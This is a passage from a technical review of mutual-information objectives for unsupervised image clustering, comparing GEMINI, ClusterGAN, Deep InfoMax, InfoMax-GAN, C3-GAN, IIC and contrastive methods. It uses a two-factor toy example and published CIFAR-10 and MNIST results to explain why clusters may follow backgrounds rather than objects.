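Two of the distances they test account for geometry. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts each image into a list of features and measures the distance between the average features of two groups. In the simplest case the features are the pixels, so MMD is the distance between two average images. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the images of one group must move to turn that group into the other.

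A pixel-space distance would again favour grouping the images by background in the two-factor example. The table compares the objectives for the three partitions, using straight-line distance between the 1,024 pixel values. Both versions of GEMINI give the same results here.

| What the code follows | Mutual information | GEMINI with MMD | GEMINI with Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.693 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
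| Shape | 0.693 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Parity | 0.693 | 0 | 3.0 |

The average dark image is far from the average light image, but the average images for the two shapes differ in only 100 pixels. If the distance counted only those 100 pixels, shape would still score 3.0 and the other two partitions would score 0. GEMINI therefore does rank the partitions, but the ranking comes from the distance.

Ohl and colleagues found the same dependence with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A Wasserstein GEMINI separated the crescents when the distance between two points was measured by the number of neighbouring points on the path between them. They note that with straight-line distance it would have cut across both crescents, much as mutual information did.

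On MNIST, where pixel distance is a reasonable guide to the digit, GEMINI did better than mutual information. A network with one hidden layer reached an ARI of 0.320 with mutual information and 0.471 with the best GEMINI, which used the Wasserstein distance. K-means on pixels scored 0.367. With LeNet-5, a small convolutional network designed for digits, mutual information fell to 0.138, while the best GEMINI still reached 0.463. This suggests that changing the network can change the result a lot when the objective leaves the choice of partition to the network.

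For CIFAR-10, Ohl and colleagues compared pixel distance with distance between features from SimCLR. Others had trained this network without labels to recognise altered copies of the same image. Ohl and colleagues tried MMD and Wasserstein in both versions of GEMINI, and the table gives the best ARI of the four combinations. ResNet-18 is a deeper convolutional network.

| Information about distance | LeNet-5 | ResNet-18 | K-means |
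|---|---|---|---|
| None (mutual information) | 0.026 | 0.008 | – |
| Pixels | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| SimCLR features | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.147 |

With pixel distance, GEMINI was hardly better than k-means on pixels, and all the scores were close to chance. Ohl and colleagues comment that straight-line distance between images does not show how far a cat is from a dog. They did not examine what the images in each cluster had in common, so the experiment does not confirm that images were again grouped by colour or background. The two-factor calculation gives a reason to expect this, and the low scores are compatible with it.

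SimCLR features roughly tripled the best scores, but k-means on the same features did about as well as GEMINI, so nearly all of the improvement came from the features. Ohl and colleagues stress that they trained their clustering networks without altered copies of images. But SimCLR itself was trained with such copies, so the distance based on its features still carried the information that a cropped or recoloured cat is the same cat.

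## Mutual information with intermediate layers

Mukherjee and colleagues propose maximising mutual information between an intermediate convolutional layer and the generated image, but do not specify which network the layer belongs to. In their CIFAR-10 model, the generator expands its 60 input numbers into grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 positions before it produces the 32 × 32 image. The encoder and discriminator use similar grids in reverse order. The proposal's effect depends on which of these layers is used.

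### A layer of the generator

Write h for the values in a hidden layer of the generator. The generator computes the image from h, so once h is known, nothing about the image remains uncertain:

I(h;x) = H(x) − H(x|h) = H(x)

With values of finite precision, as on a computer, maximising I(h;x), the mutual information between a layer and the image computed from it, means maximising the entropy of the generated images, or their variety. The result is the same for every layer of the generator, and the cluster code does not appear in it. With exact real numbers, I(h;x) is usually infinite.

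In the two-factor example, a generator that produces the four images equally often has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whether its code follows the background, the shape, parity or nothing. Meaningless detail would raise the entropy further. If the 224 constant pixels varied independently between two shades, they would add 224 · ln 2, or 155 nats, whereas the object's shape contributes 0.69. The rest of the GAN loss would limit this, because the discriminator would penalise variation that the training images do not have. The new term would then mainly discourage repetition in the generator's output, without affecting which images share a code.

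### A layer computed from the image

If h belongs to the encoder or the discriminator, the network computes it from the image, and the other conditional entropy vanishes:

I(h;x) = H(h) − H(h|x) = H(h)

This quantity reaches its maximum, H(x), when different images always produce different values of h. A layer that copies the pixels achieves this, and so does one that scrambles them reversibly. *Efficient Distribution Matching of Representations via Noise-Injected Deep InfoMax* (2024) notes that mutual information is invariant under diffeomorphisms (smooth transformations with a smooth inverse). The first convolutional layer of ClusterGAN's CIFAR-10 encoder has 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 values, compared with 3,072 in the image, so it can retain every detail of the background.

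ClusterGAN's loss may already achieve most of what this term would reward, because it trains the encoder to recover the latent input z. If an encoder layer contains enough information to recover z exactly, it also determines the image, so I(h;x) is at its maximum. On MNIST, the mean squared error in recovering z was 0.0004, well below the variance of 0.01 in each noise value. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report this error for CIFAR-10, where it may have been higher.

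### The code and a hidden layer

Since neither H(x) nor H(h) mentions the code, one might read the proposal more generously, as maximising information between the code and a layer that the encoder computes from the image. By the data-processing inequality,

I(c;h) ≤ I(c;x) ≤ ln K

The mutual information has the same upper bound as in InfoGAN, and a code that follows the background can reach it. ClusterGAN's encoder also predicts the code through its own hidden layers. If it predicts the code well, each of those layers must already contain the information needed to do so.

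The term would make a difference if the layer contained no information about the background. Suppose h records only the object's shape in the two-factor example. Then I(c;h) is 0.69 nats for a code that follows shape and 0 for one that follows background or parity, so maximising it would select the partition by shape. But the term does not remove the background from the layer, so some other part of the training has to do that first. Otherwise, an encoder trained jointly with the generator can retain the background, and the code can follow it.

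### Making the layer choose

A narrow layer can't keep everything, which at least forces a choice. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, relate the information in a layer to how well a decoder can reconstruct the image from it:

I(x;h) ≥ H(x) − R

Here R is the expected reconstruction error, which is minus the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image. Lowering the error raises the bound, so an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer already maximises information between an intermediate layer and the image. Piróg and Kwaśnicka used the compressed CIFAR-10 images from such a network and found green, blue and white clusters. This is about the most direct existing evidence that the plain version of the proposal might fail, although their autoencoder was small and had no discriminator.

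Reconstruction error tends to favour large backgrounds, but another way of estimating information would favour other content. An estimator that can detect only simple relationships between the layer and the image leaves the rest out of its estimate, so this restriction influences what the layer learns. Hjelm and colleagues chose an estimator that compares parts of an image with the whole.

### How Deep InfoMax works

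Their method, Deep InfoMax, trains an encoder on real images and needs no generator. On CIFAR-10, the encoder resembles the discriminator of a convolutional GAN. Training works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into an 8 × 8 grid of local vectors u₁ to u₆₄. Each describes a patch of about 10 × 10 pixels.
2. Further layers condense the whole grid into one global vector v of 64 numbers.
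3. A small network, the critic T, receives a local vector and a global vector and returns a score.
4. The critic and the encoder learn together to give high scores to pairs from the same image and low scores to pairs from different images.

With x′ for a second, randomly chosen image, one version of the objective is the average over all positions i of

E[−sp(−T(uᵢ(x), v(x)))] − E[sp(T(uᵢ(x′), v(x)))], where sp(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ)

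If the critic cannot tell matching from mismatched pairs and scores them all 0, the objective is −2 ln 2, or −1.39. Its upper limit is 0, for a critic that is always right and completely confident. The objective is the usual loss for a two-way classifier with its sign reversed, and it rises with mutual information but does not estimate its exact value. In another version, InfoNCE, the critic picks the matching local vector out of a long list. InfoNCE gave somewhat better features in most tests but needed many mismatched pairs, while the number of mismatched pairs made little difference to the two-way version.

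Averaging over positions distinguishes this objective from plain information maximisation. A global vector with limited capacity can hold only some of what the image contains. Recording a property visible in every patch helps the critic with all 64 patches, while recording a speck of noise in one corner helps with only one. Hjelm and colleagues therefore expect the vector to record what the patches share and leave out local noise.

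For comparison, they trained a global version, in which the critic receives the entire grid of local vectors at once, together with v. This is close to the proposal of Mukherjee and colleagues, since the grid is an intermediate convolutional layer. The global version does not constrain which details the encoder passes on.

To test the features, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small neural network, with labels, to predict the CIFAR-10 class from the global vector. It classified 69.1% of the images correctly with the local version of Deep InfoMax, 43.2% with the global version, and 54.6% with the latents of a VAE. Using the local version's last convolutional layer instead, it reached 75.2%, about the same as the 75.4% of a network with a similar architecture that learned entirely from labels. Comparing patches with the whole therefore made the class much easier to predict than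 comparing the full layer with the whole. These figures are not clustering accuracies, because the classifier was trained with labels.

The choice of layer also mattered, but only for the local version. That version worked best with the next-to-last convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, and with the layer before that on datasets of larger images. The researchers suggest that the size of the image patch each local vector covers may explain the difference.

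### Backgrounds are shared as well

A blue sky is visible in most patches of a photograph, so the argument for the local version applies to it as much as to an object. If the pixels in the two-factor example are arranged in a 32 × 32 square and cut into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the 700 background pixels occupy at least 44 patches. An object that fills a compact block of 10 × 10 pixels touches at most 16. If the global vector can hold only one two-valued property, recording the background gives an average of at least 44/64 · ln 2, or 0.48 nats per patch, and recording the shape gives at most 16/64 · ln 2, or 0.17 nats. Maximising the local objective would therefore lead the vector to record the background.

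A vector of 64 numbers can hold both properties, so the real method is less likely to drop the shape. Objects in CIFAR-10 also often fill much of the frame, so fur or metal can be visible in as many patches as the sky. This may be why the local version helped so much with the classes. But nothing in the objective removes the background, so a later clustering step could still group images by it.

The published evidence is mixed. Hjelm and colleagues took images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and found the test images with the most similar global vectors. They judged these neighbours by eye, and those from the local version made much more sense than those from the global one. Yet many shared colours, shapes or texture with the original image without sharing its class, which they mention as a possible problem with relying on what patches have in common. They did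 not measure the background separately.

Results on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, fit the same explanation. Its labels include "lipstick" and "smiling", which concern small parts of the picture, and the global term mattered more for classification there than on other datasets. The local objective evidently helps less with properties confined to a few patches, so it would also help less with recognising a small bird in a large sky.

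Two additions to the method change what the encoder is rewarded for. The first hides part of the image when computing the global vector, but still compares that vector with local vectors from the complete image. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.7% to 72.9%. It rewards the encoder for predicting hidden parts from visible ones, and a uniform sky is easy to predict. The second trains a network to predict a patch's position from its local vector and the global vector. Patches of clear sky look much alike, so this task should reward encoding the layout rather than the background colour. It raised accuracy only to 71.6% alone, but the two additions together reached 74.0%. Hjelm and colleagues did not report whether either addition made the vector less sensitive to background.

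### More information and worse features

Hjelm and colleagues also estimated how much information each global vector contained about the image. The table shows this estimate beside the accuracy of a linear classifier trained with labels. The last column shows how closely a separately trained decoder could reconstruct the image, where 1 is a perfect copy.

| Method | Estimated information, nats | Accuracy from global vector | Accuracy from last convolutional layer | Reconstruction |
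|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep InfoMax, local | 45.1 | 49.6% | 63.3% | 0.37 |
| Deep InfoMax, global | 49.6 | 29.1% | 46.8% | 0.49 |
| VAE | 93.0 | 39.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Deep InfoMax, local and global | 101.7 | 18.6% | 57.6% | 0.53 |

Of the four methods, the combined one had the most information in its global vector and the lowest accuracy from it, while the local version had the least information and the highest accuracy. A linear classifier can miss class information that a more flexible one would find, so the combined method's 18.6% accuracy doesn't mean that its vector had lost the class. Still, the table contradicts any simple rule that more information about an image makes its category easier to recover. Ohl and colleagues cite Tschannen and colleagues (2020), who similarly found that high mutual information hardly predicts how useful continuous features will be for a later task.

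The estimates need caution. They come from a network trained to maximise the Donsker–Varadhan lower bound on mutual information. *Image Clustering using an Augmented Generative Adversarial Network and Information Maximization* (Ntelemis, Jin and Thomas, 2020) cites work by McAllester and Stratos on the statistical limitations of such measurements. These limitations can be severe. If someone draws N times from N² equally likely images, there is about a 61% chance that no image repeats. A dataset of N different images is therefore compatible with a world that contains only N² images, where an image's entropy is 2 ln N and its mutual information with anything else cannot exceed this.

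For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, 2 ln N is 22 nats. Without assumptions about how images are distributed, no method can use this dataset to guarantee that the mutual information is much higher than that. Estimates of 93 or 102 nats may be correct, but they are not guaranteed lower bounds. The ranking of the estimates is more credible than their size, because Hjelm and colleagues found that the estimates agreed well with the reconstruction scores.

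The InfoNCE estimate also has an upper limit. If the critic chooses among n candidates, the estimate cannot exceed ln n, however large the true mutual information is. With 4,096 candidates, the limit is 8.3 nats. A low limit does not necessarily matter for training, because the useful part of Deep InfoMax is the choice of pairs the critic compares. But a loss term labelled "mutual information" may behave quite differently from the quantity in the equations.

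### InfoMax-GAN

*InfoMax-GAN* (Lee, Tran and Cheung, 2020) adds the comparison of parts and wholes to a GAN. The local vectors come from the discriminator's next-to-last feature map, and the global vector comes from its final features. The discriminator learns the comparison on real images, while the generator is rewarded for making images on which the comparison succeeds. The new term has a weight of 0.2 in both losses. Of all these designs, this one comes nearest to the wording of the ClusterGAN proposal, because it directly rewards the generator for mutual information between an intermediate convolutional layer and features of the generated image.

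The critic has to match a global vector with a local vector from the same image, out of all the local vectors in the batch. For N images with M × M positions each, there are N · M² candidates. Unlike Deep InfoMax, InfoMax-GAN counts the other positions of the same image as wrong answers too. For a given image, the probabilities of its M² positions can add up to at most 1, and the loss is an average of their negative logarithms, so it is lowest when every position gets 1/M². The global vector should therefore match all parts of its image equally well, as Lee and colleagues intended. This favours uniform backgrounds, because patches of clear sky, for example, are hard to tell apart and so easy to match equally well.

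Lee and colleagues aimed to improve generated images rather than to cluster them, and their generator has no cluster code. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from a classification network; lower scores are better. The added term reduced FID from 18.6 to 17.1 on CIFAR-10, and from 65.7 to 58.9 on 128 × 128 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Training also failed less often. With one discriminator update per generator update on CIFAR-10, the original GAN ended with an FID of 165 and InfoMax-GAN with 24.

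Another of their experiments supports the idea that such a term rewards variety. They used real CIFAR-10 images to imitate a generator that produces all ten classes, one that produces a single class, and one that repeats a single image. The critic matched vectors best with all ten classes, consistently less well with a single class, and almost never with the repeated image. A generator can therefore reduce its loss by covering more classes. But more varied colours would also make images easier to tell apart, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of colour from that of class.

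### Clustering a discriminator's features

Ntelemis and colleagues do cluster CIFAR-10, in two separate stages. They first train a convolutional GAN whose discriminator receives each image together with a map of its edges, made with Sobel filters. Then they discard the generator and take 1,024 numbers from a hidden layer of the discriminator as the features h of each real image. A second network learns to assign clusters from these features. Its information term, to be minimised, is

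max(KL(p(c) ‖ uniform) − δ, 0) + H(c|h)

where p(c) is the share of images in each cluster. With δ = 0, the expression equals ln K − I(h;c), so minimising it maximises information between the cluster and a hidden layer. A small positive δ tolerates slightly unequal clusters.

Any confident division into equal clusters would satisfy this term, so two other terms narrow the choice. One penalises the network if an image changes cluster after a small change to its features, chosen to be as disruptive as possible. The other penalises it if the image changes cluster when a random 10% of the discriminator's units are switched off. Images with similar features therefore tend to stay in the same cluster. The network also has several output layers that learn at the same time, including one with 50 clusters instead of ten.

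One-to-one accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 69.2% over five runs. K-means on the same group's discriminator features reached 52.4%, so the second network added about 17 points. Both results are far above ClusterGAN's 28%, which shows that a GAN can contain much more information about the classes than its cluster code does.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from mutual information. Ntelemis and colleagues tested each stability penalty alone and both together, and found that both together worked best, but they kept the information term unchanged throughout. Removing it would not have made a useful comparison, because it stops the network from putting every image in the same cluster, which would make both penalties zero. Which of the many balanced partitions the network finds depends on the features and the penalties. The researchers likewise say that the method relies heavily on how well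 the discriminator's features separate the classes.

The edge maps are not a full explanation either. The discriminator still receives the original image, including its colour. On CIFAR-10, the edge maps raised the accuracy of a linear classifier, trained with labels, from 61.1% to 71.2%. On STL-10, a related set of larger photographs, they raised k-means accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.6%. Labels may also have influenced the settings, since the strength of the worst-case change that Ntelemis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 was the one that did best when they compared several values against the labels.

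### C3-GAN and its separate background

Another way to keep the background out of the code is to generate it separately. *Contrastive Fine-Grained Class Clustering via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kim and Ha, 2021) does this with C3-GAN, a model designed to tell apart similar things such as species of bird. One generator makes the background from random noise alone. A second receives both the noise and the cluster code, and makes an object and a mask that marks its outline. The model randomly shifts, turns and resizes the object before combining it with the background. A bird moved slightly against leaves still looks plausible, but a piece of background that moved with it would leave visible errors. The discriminator therefore pushes the generators to separate the object from the background, without any labels.

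The information term works on the discriminator's features h. C3-GAN also learns one vector l_k for each code value, which serves as the centre of a cluster, and defines the probability of a code as

Q(c = k | x) = exp(sim(h, l_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(h, lⱼ)/τ)

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is 0.1. Training minimises −log Q for the code that produced the image. This is InfoGAN's bound with a form of Q that pulls features towards the centre of their own cluster and away from the others. The mutual information itself still does not favour one balanced partition over another.

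A second information term requires the code to be recoverable from the object alone. In the two-factor example, the background generator never receives the code, so the code cannot determine the background. But the object generator receives both the noise and the code, so it could still make the code follow parity by choosing the shape to suit the background. The object alone would then contain no information about the code. The second term rules this out, so the code can only represent shape.

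Kim and Ha tested the model on four datasets. The table gives the one-to-one accuracy of C3-GAN and two methods they ran for comparison. SCAN, a non-generative method, starts from features learned without labels and trains a network to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours.

| Method | 200 bird species | 196 car models | 120 dog breeds | 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
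| InfoGAN | 8.6% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 23.2% |
| SCAN | 11.9% | 8.8% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| C3-GAN | 27.6% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 67.8% |

With the code fixed, C3-GAN drew the same species of bird in different poses and against different backgrounds. Changing the code while keeping the noise fixed changed the species but not the pose or background. ClusterGAN did not separate category from pose and background in this way on CIFAR-10, though each bird picture shows one object of a known general kind, and colour often helps to identify the species.

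To find out what mattered, Kim and Ha altered one component at a time on the bird dataset:

| Version | Accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Full C3-GAN | 27.6% | 0.53 |
| Without extra clusters during training | 22.7% | 0.50 |
| Without random movement of the object | 16.6% | 0.47 |
| Ordinary softmax in the information term | 14.5% | 0.45 |

Without the random movement, the model no longer separated the object from the background, and accuracy fell by 11 points to 16.6%. That is still nearly twice InfoGAN's score, so other parts of C3-GAN help even when the separation fails. One of these parts, which InfoGAN lacks, is a loss on real images that compares altered copies of the same picture.

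In the last row, Kim and Ha replaced the contrastive form of Q with a plain softmax classifier. Both versions reward recovery of the code, so the 13-point difference comes from how the discriminator arranges its features, not from removing the mutual-information term. The three losses of accuracy add up to 29 points, more than the full model's score, so the components depend on one another and one can't assign each a separate share of the success.

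### A direct test of the proposal

None of these three GANs isolates the change that Mukherjee and colleagues had in mind. InfoMax-GAN has no code to turn into clusters, Ntelemis and colleagues introduced mutual information only after their GAN was finished, and C3-GAN combined it with a separate background generator. A direct test would involve training ClusterGAN on CIFAR-10 with and without the extra term, several times each, and reporting which layer and estimator were used. The results could then be compared on how well the clusters match the classes and how similar the colours are within each cluster.

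The equations predict that the plain version of the term should make the generated images more varied, or the hidden layer more detailed, but have no systematic effect on whether the code follows objects or backgrounds. If the clusters did move towards the classes, the next step would be to compare estimators. If the improvement appeared only when the estimator compared patches with the whole image, that would suggest it came from this comparison rather than from mutual information itself.

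## Mutual information between two altered views of an image

Deep InfoMax compares parts of an image with the whole, so it rewards whatever the parts have in common, including a blue sky. Researchers have more influence over the comparison if they compare two randomly altered copies of the same image, called views. For example, if the alterations change the colours, the colour of one view reveals less about the other. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques, 2018) uses this idea to cluster images directly. Its method, IIC, has no generator and maximises the mutual information between the cluster assignments of the two views.

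### From two views to one table

Training repeats these steps:

1. A random alteration turns each image x into a second view x′.
2. The same network receives both views and outputs K probabilities for each, p(c | x) and p(c′ | x′).
3. Multiplying every probability for the first view by every probability for the second gives a K-by-K table for the pair.
4. Averaging these tables over many pairs gives the joint table P. The order of the views is arbitrary, so IIC also averages P with its mirror image across the diagonal.
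5. An update to the network's weights raises the mutual information in P.

Write Pₖⱼ for the entry in row k and column j, and Pₖ for the sum of row k, which is the average share of images in cluster k. The objective is then

I(c;c′) = Σₖ Σⱼ Pₖⱼ · ln(Pₖⱼ / (Pₖ · Pⱼ))

Clusters are discrete, so the formula gives the exact mutual information in the table, without the critic that Deep InfoMax needs.

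Take two images and two clusters. For the first image, the network gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for one view and (0.8, 0.2) for the other. For the second image it gives (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). The top-left entry is 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 for the first image and 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.02 for the second, which average to 0.37. The full table, after averaging with its mirror image, is:

| | Second view in cluster 1 | Second view in cluster 2 |
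|---|---|---|
| First view in cluster 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| First view in cluster 2 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Each row and column adds up to 0.5, so the mutual information is

2 · 0.37 · ln(0.37/0.25) + 2 · 0.13 · ln(0.13/0.25) = 0.12 nats

The most probable cluster is already the same for both views of each image. The score is low only because the probabilities are too far from 0 and 1. If the network gave that cluster a probability of 1 for every view, the diagonal entries would rise to 0.5 and the score to ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

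The formula also discourages empty clusters, because I(c;c′) = H(c) − H(c|c′) and H(c) is largest when the clusters are equal in size. If every image goes into cluster 1, the table has a 1 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere, and the score is 0. A 90/10 split on which both views always agree scores 0.325 nats, less than half as much as an even split. Giving every image equal probabilities also scores 0, since all four entries are then 0.25. Ji and colleagues contrast this with methods that combine k-means with feature learning, in which one cluster can dominate or others can disappear.

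The small number of clusters, K, also matters because it forces the network to discard almost everything about the image, and the alterations influence what it keeps. If the number of outputs were unlimited, the network could copy its input and reach I(x;x′), the maximum that the data-processing inequality allows.

### Which partition the alterations favour

If the two views were identical, background, shape and parity would all score 0.693 nats in the two-factor example, as in InfoGAN. Now suppose that recolouring switches the background of the second view between dark and light in 30% of cases. The network can still read the shape correctly in 98% of second views, and its shape errors are independent of the background switches.

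For two equally large clusters, if the views land in different clusters with probability ε, the score is

I(c;c′) = ln 2 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

Parity changes when exactly one of the two factors does, which has a probability of 0.3 · 0.98 + 0.7 · 0.02 = 0.308. The three partitions no longer tie:

| What the code follows | Views in different clusters | Mutual information, nats |
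|---|---|---|
| Background | 30% | 0.082 |
| Shape | 2% | 0.595 |
| Parity | 30.8% | 0.076 |

The preference for shape comes from the choice to recolour the images. With the same formula and dataset, an alteration that redrew the object in 30% of cases and left the background readable in 98% would give background 0.595 nats and shape 0.082. If someone only cropped the images and the background survived in every pair, background would score 0.693 nats, while shape, still preserved in 98% of pairs, would score 0.595.

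The alteration also has to be random. If recolouring turned every dark background light and every light one dark, the background of one view would perfectly predict the background of the other, and the background partition would again score 0.693. It scores 0 when the background changes in exactly half of the pairs. Peng, Desrosiers and Pedersoli (2019), in *Transformation-based Regularization for Information-based Deep Clustering*, similarly point out that this objective requires the two outputs to contain the same information, but not to be the same.

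With four clusters, the code can record both shape and background, and the score is the sum of the two, 0.082 + 0.595 = 0.677 nats. This is more than shape alone can score, so the objective favours splitting the squares into dark and light ones even though the background is unreliable. By the data-processing inequality, splitting a cluster can never lower the mutual information. If K exceeds the number of categories, the extra clusters will therefore tend to record some other property that partly survives the alterations.

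When Ji and colleagues used the same formula to divide photographs into regions, it favoured backgrounds such as sky and grass, which researchers want a CIFAR-10 clusterer to ignore. They altered the images and also paired each small patch with nearby patches, which usually show the same surface. On COCO-Stuff-3, a set of photographs with labels for sky, ground and plants, the clusters matched the labels of 72.3% of pixels, compared with 52.2% for k-means.

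People also use what they know about the categories when they choose alterations. In *Converge to Surprise*, Zhang and Liu used no labels in training, but they knew that a mirrored digit no longer belongs to its class, so they randomly mirrored the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and not the digits. The zeros in USPS range from tall and thin to short and wide. Knowing that these are the same digit, they added a random stretch along one axis so that width would stop being a useful cue. Without the stretch, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 83.4%.

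They also tried leaving out the alterations. The network still received the two chessboard halves of each image separately, but the halves now had the same brightness, size and angle. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 30.1% on MNIST and from 64.1% to 26.9% on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, NMI, which penalises splitting less, also fell from 0.96 to 0.49, so the digits had not merely split into more clusters. Zhang and Liu attribute the drop to stroke thickness, brightness and overall shape, which both halves shared.

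### IIC's results on CIFAR-10

For photographs, Ji and colleagues combined random crops, horizontal flips and random colour changes. They also applied a Sobel filter, which they say discourages clustering by "trivial cues such as colour" and favours more meaningful ones such as shape. They therefore chose which cues to favour before training, a choice Mukherjee and colleagues had left to ClusterGAN's training.

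IIC's network had five copies of its final layer, each with different starting weights. The copy with the lowest loss placed 61.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the average over all five was 57.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. The copies shared the rest of the network, so this spread doesn't show how much the result would vary between separate training runs. Choosing the copy by its loss requires no labels, whereas choosing a run by purity, as ClusterGAN did, requires them. In the same comparison, k-means on the images reached 22.9%, k-means on the features of an ordinary GAN 31.5%, and the best earlier clustering method 52.2%.

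The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time on STL-10:

| Version of IIC | Accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.6% |
| One copy of the final layer instead of five | 57.6% |
| Without the unlabelled images of other kinds of object | 49.9% |
| One altered copy of each image per batch instead of five | 47.0% |
| Without a second output that has extra clusters | 43.8% |

Using several altered copies of each image added more than 12 points to the accuracy, which fits the idea that the network learns from the alterations which details to ignore. The second output, which divides the images into more clusters during training and is then discarded, added even more. The researchers did not report a version without the colour changes or the Sobel filter, so we can't tell from the table how much of the accuracy depended on suppressing colour.

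### The same objective with other alterations

Peng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the alterations by changing only how the second view differed from the first. They kept IIC's objective and used the same network for each dataset, without extra clusters or copies of the final layer. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| How the second view differs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
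|---|---|---|
| Crop, resizing, horizontal flip and colour change | 97.9% | 31.9% |
| Blend with another image | 59.5% | 20.3% |
| Small change chosen to lower the mutual information | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| Small change chosen to disrupt the cluster probabilities | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| Some regions hidden | 33.5% | 17.1% |
| Random noise on every pixel | 60.5% | 17.1% |

On CIFAR-10, only the first set of alterations raised accuracy well above 20%, and the gain was far larger than the variation between runs. But that set combines several alterations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the colour changes or the crops helped more.

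The two-factor example suggests why small changes and noise do little to help a model group images by object and, if anything, favour grouping by background. The two backgrounds are about 15.9 apart in pixel distance and the two shapes only 6, so a change of size 4 can move an image past the midpoint between the shapes but not past the midpoint between the backgrounds. Averaging also removes random noise more thoroughly over 700 background pixels than over 100 object pixels.

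IMSAT, a 2017 method by Weihua Hu and colleagues, combines mutual information between image and cluster with a penalty on images that change cluster after a small disturbance. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.6%, but it clustered features from a network already trained on ImageNet. When Peng and colleagues applied their own version of IMSAT to the raw images, it reached 97.7% on MNIST but only 18.4% on CIFAR-10. The same version reached 75.5% on CIFAR-10 with features from an ImageNet network, so nearly all of its success on photographs came from the features.

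The objective matters as well as the alterations. Peng and colleagues also used IIC's crops and colour changes with an IMSAT-style penalty, which increases when the network gives two views different probabilities. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.5%, slightly below the 16.6% they got without the penalty. They suspect that the crops were too strong for this use, since a close crop can turn a 9 into a 0. The penalty pushes the network to give matching probabilities to every such pair, whereas under IIC's objective a mismatched pair only lowers the mutual information somewhat.

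Their best combination used IIC's objective and alterations together with IMSAT's small disturbances. It reached 37.5% with a single final layer, and 62.5% with five ordinary final layers and five that had 70 clusters each. IIC and IMSAT are now mainly of historical interest. Ntelemis and colleagues had already reached 69.2% in 2020 by clustering a discriminator's features. Zhang and Liu list later methods, including SCAN, which learns features first and clusters afterwards, and CLUDI (2025), which builds on a large pretrained encoder.

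### Cues that survive the alterations

Two views of an image can share a property that nobody wants to cluster by. The best evidence comes from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder on pairs of views but outputs a list of real numbers instead of a cluster. One such method is SimCLR, whose features raised GEMINI's scores on CIFAR-10. Its loss is lower when two views of the same image have similar features and when views of different images have different features. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) relate the first condition to low conditional entropy and the second to high entropy, the two parts of mutual information.

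Cropping usually preserves both the object's class and the photograph's mix of colours. Chen and colleagues describe these as competing features, and note that SimCLR learns significantly worse features when none of the alterations change the colours. Random colour changes solve this particular problem. To test what happens when the alterations leave some other easy cue intact, the researchers added cues to images themselves. In one dataset, they stamped an MNIST digit onto each ImageNet photograph in nine places before making the views, so that both views contained it. In another, they added extra channels to the image that held the same random number in both views.

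They found that a few bits of easily learned shared information could suppress other features or even prevent the network from learning them at all. In images with several objects, the dominant object suppressed the smaller ones. The easily learned information was artificial, and real photographs rarely contain anything so reliable, but a watermark or a camera's characteristic tint could have a similar effect.

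The formula for IIC gives the same result. Suppose that every photograph has one of ten digits stamped on it, and that the network has ten clusters. Grouping by digit would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if both views always showed the digit clearly. Grouping by object would score 1.76 nats if it put the two views in the same cluster 90% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine clusters, so the objective would favour grouping by digit.

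A well-trained contrastive encoder can also ignore a property because it can minimise the loss without it. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove this for an idealised case in which the loss compares each image with infinitely many others and the features of the data are spread uniformly. For any one feature, one encoder can reach the lowest possible loss with outputs that always separate the feature's values, and another can reach it with outputs that don't depend on the feature at all. More training or better optimisation would not determine which encoder results. The same kind of ambiguity left the grouping of images undetermined in generative models.

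Their experiments show that encoders often capture colour at the expense of shape and texture. They trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of computer-made images in which colour, shape and texture each take ten values. They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict each property from the encoders' features. The encoders with lower contrastive loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on STL-10 photographs with MNIST digits stamped on them, those with lower loss tended to make fewer errors on the digits and more on the objects.

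Robinson and colleagues reversed the preference for colour by making the comparison harder. They either lowered the temperature, which controls how much weight the loss puts on images whose features are already similar, or compared each image mainly with others that were hard for the encoder to tell apart from it. Easy comparisons gave features that recorded colour well and the other properties badly, and hard comparisons did the opposite. In the two-factor example, an encoder that compares a dark square only with other dark images can't use the background to tell them apart, so it has to use the shape.

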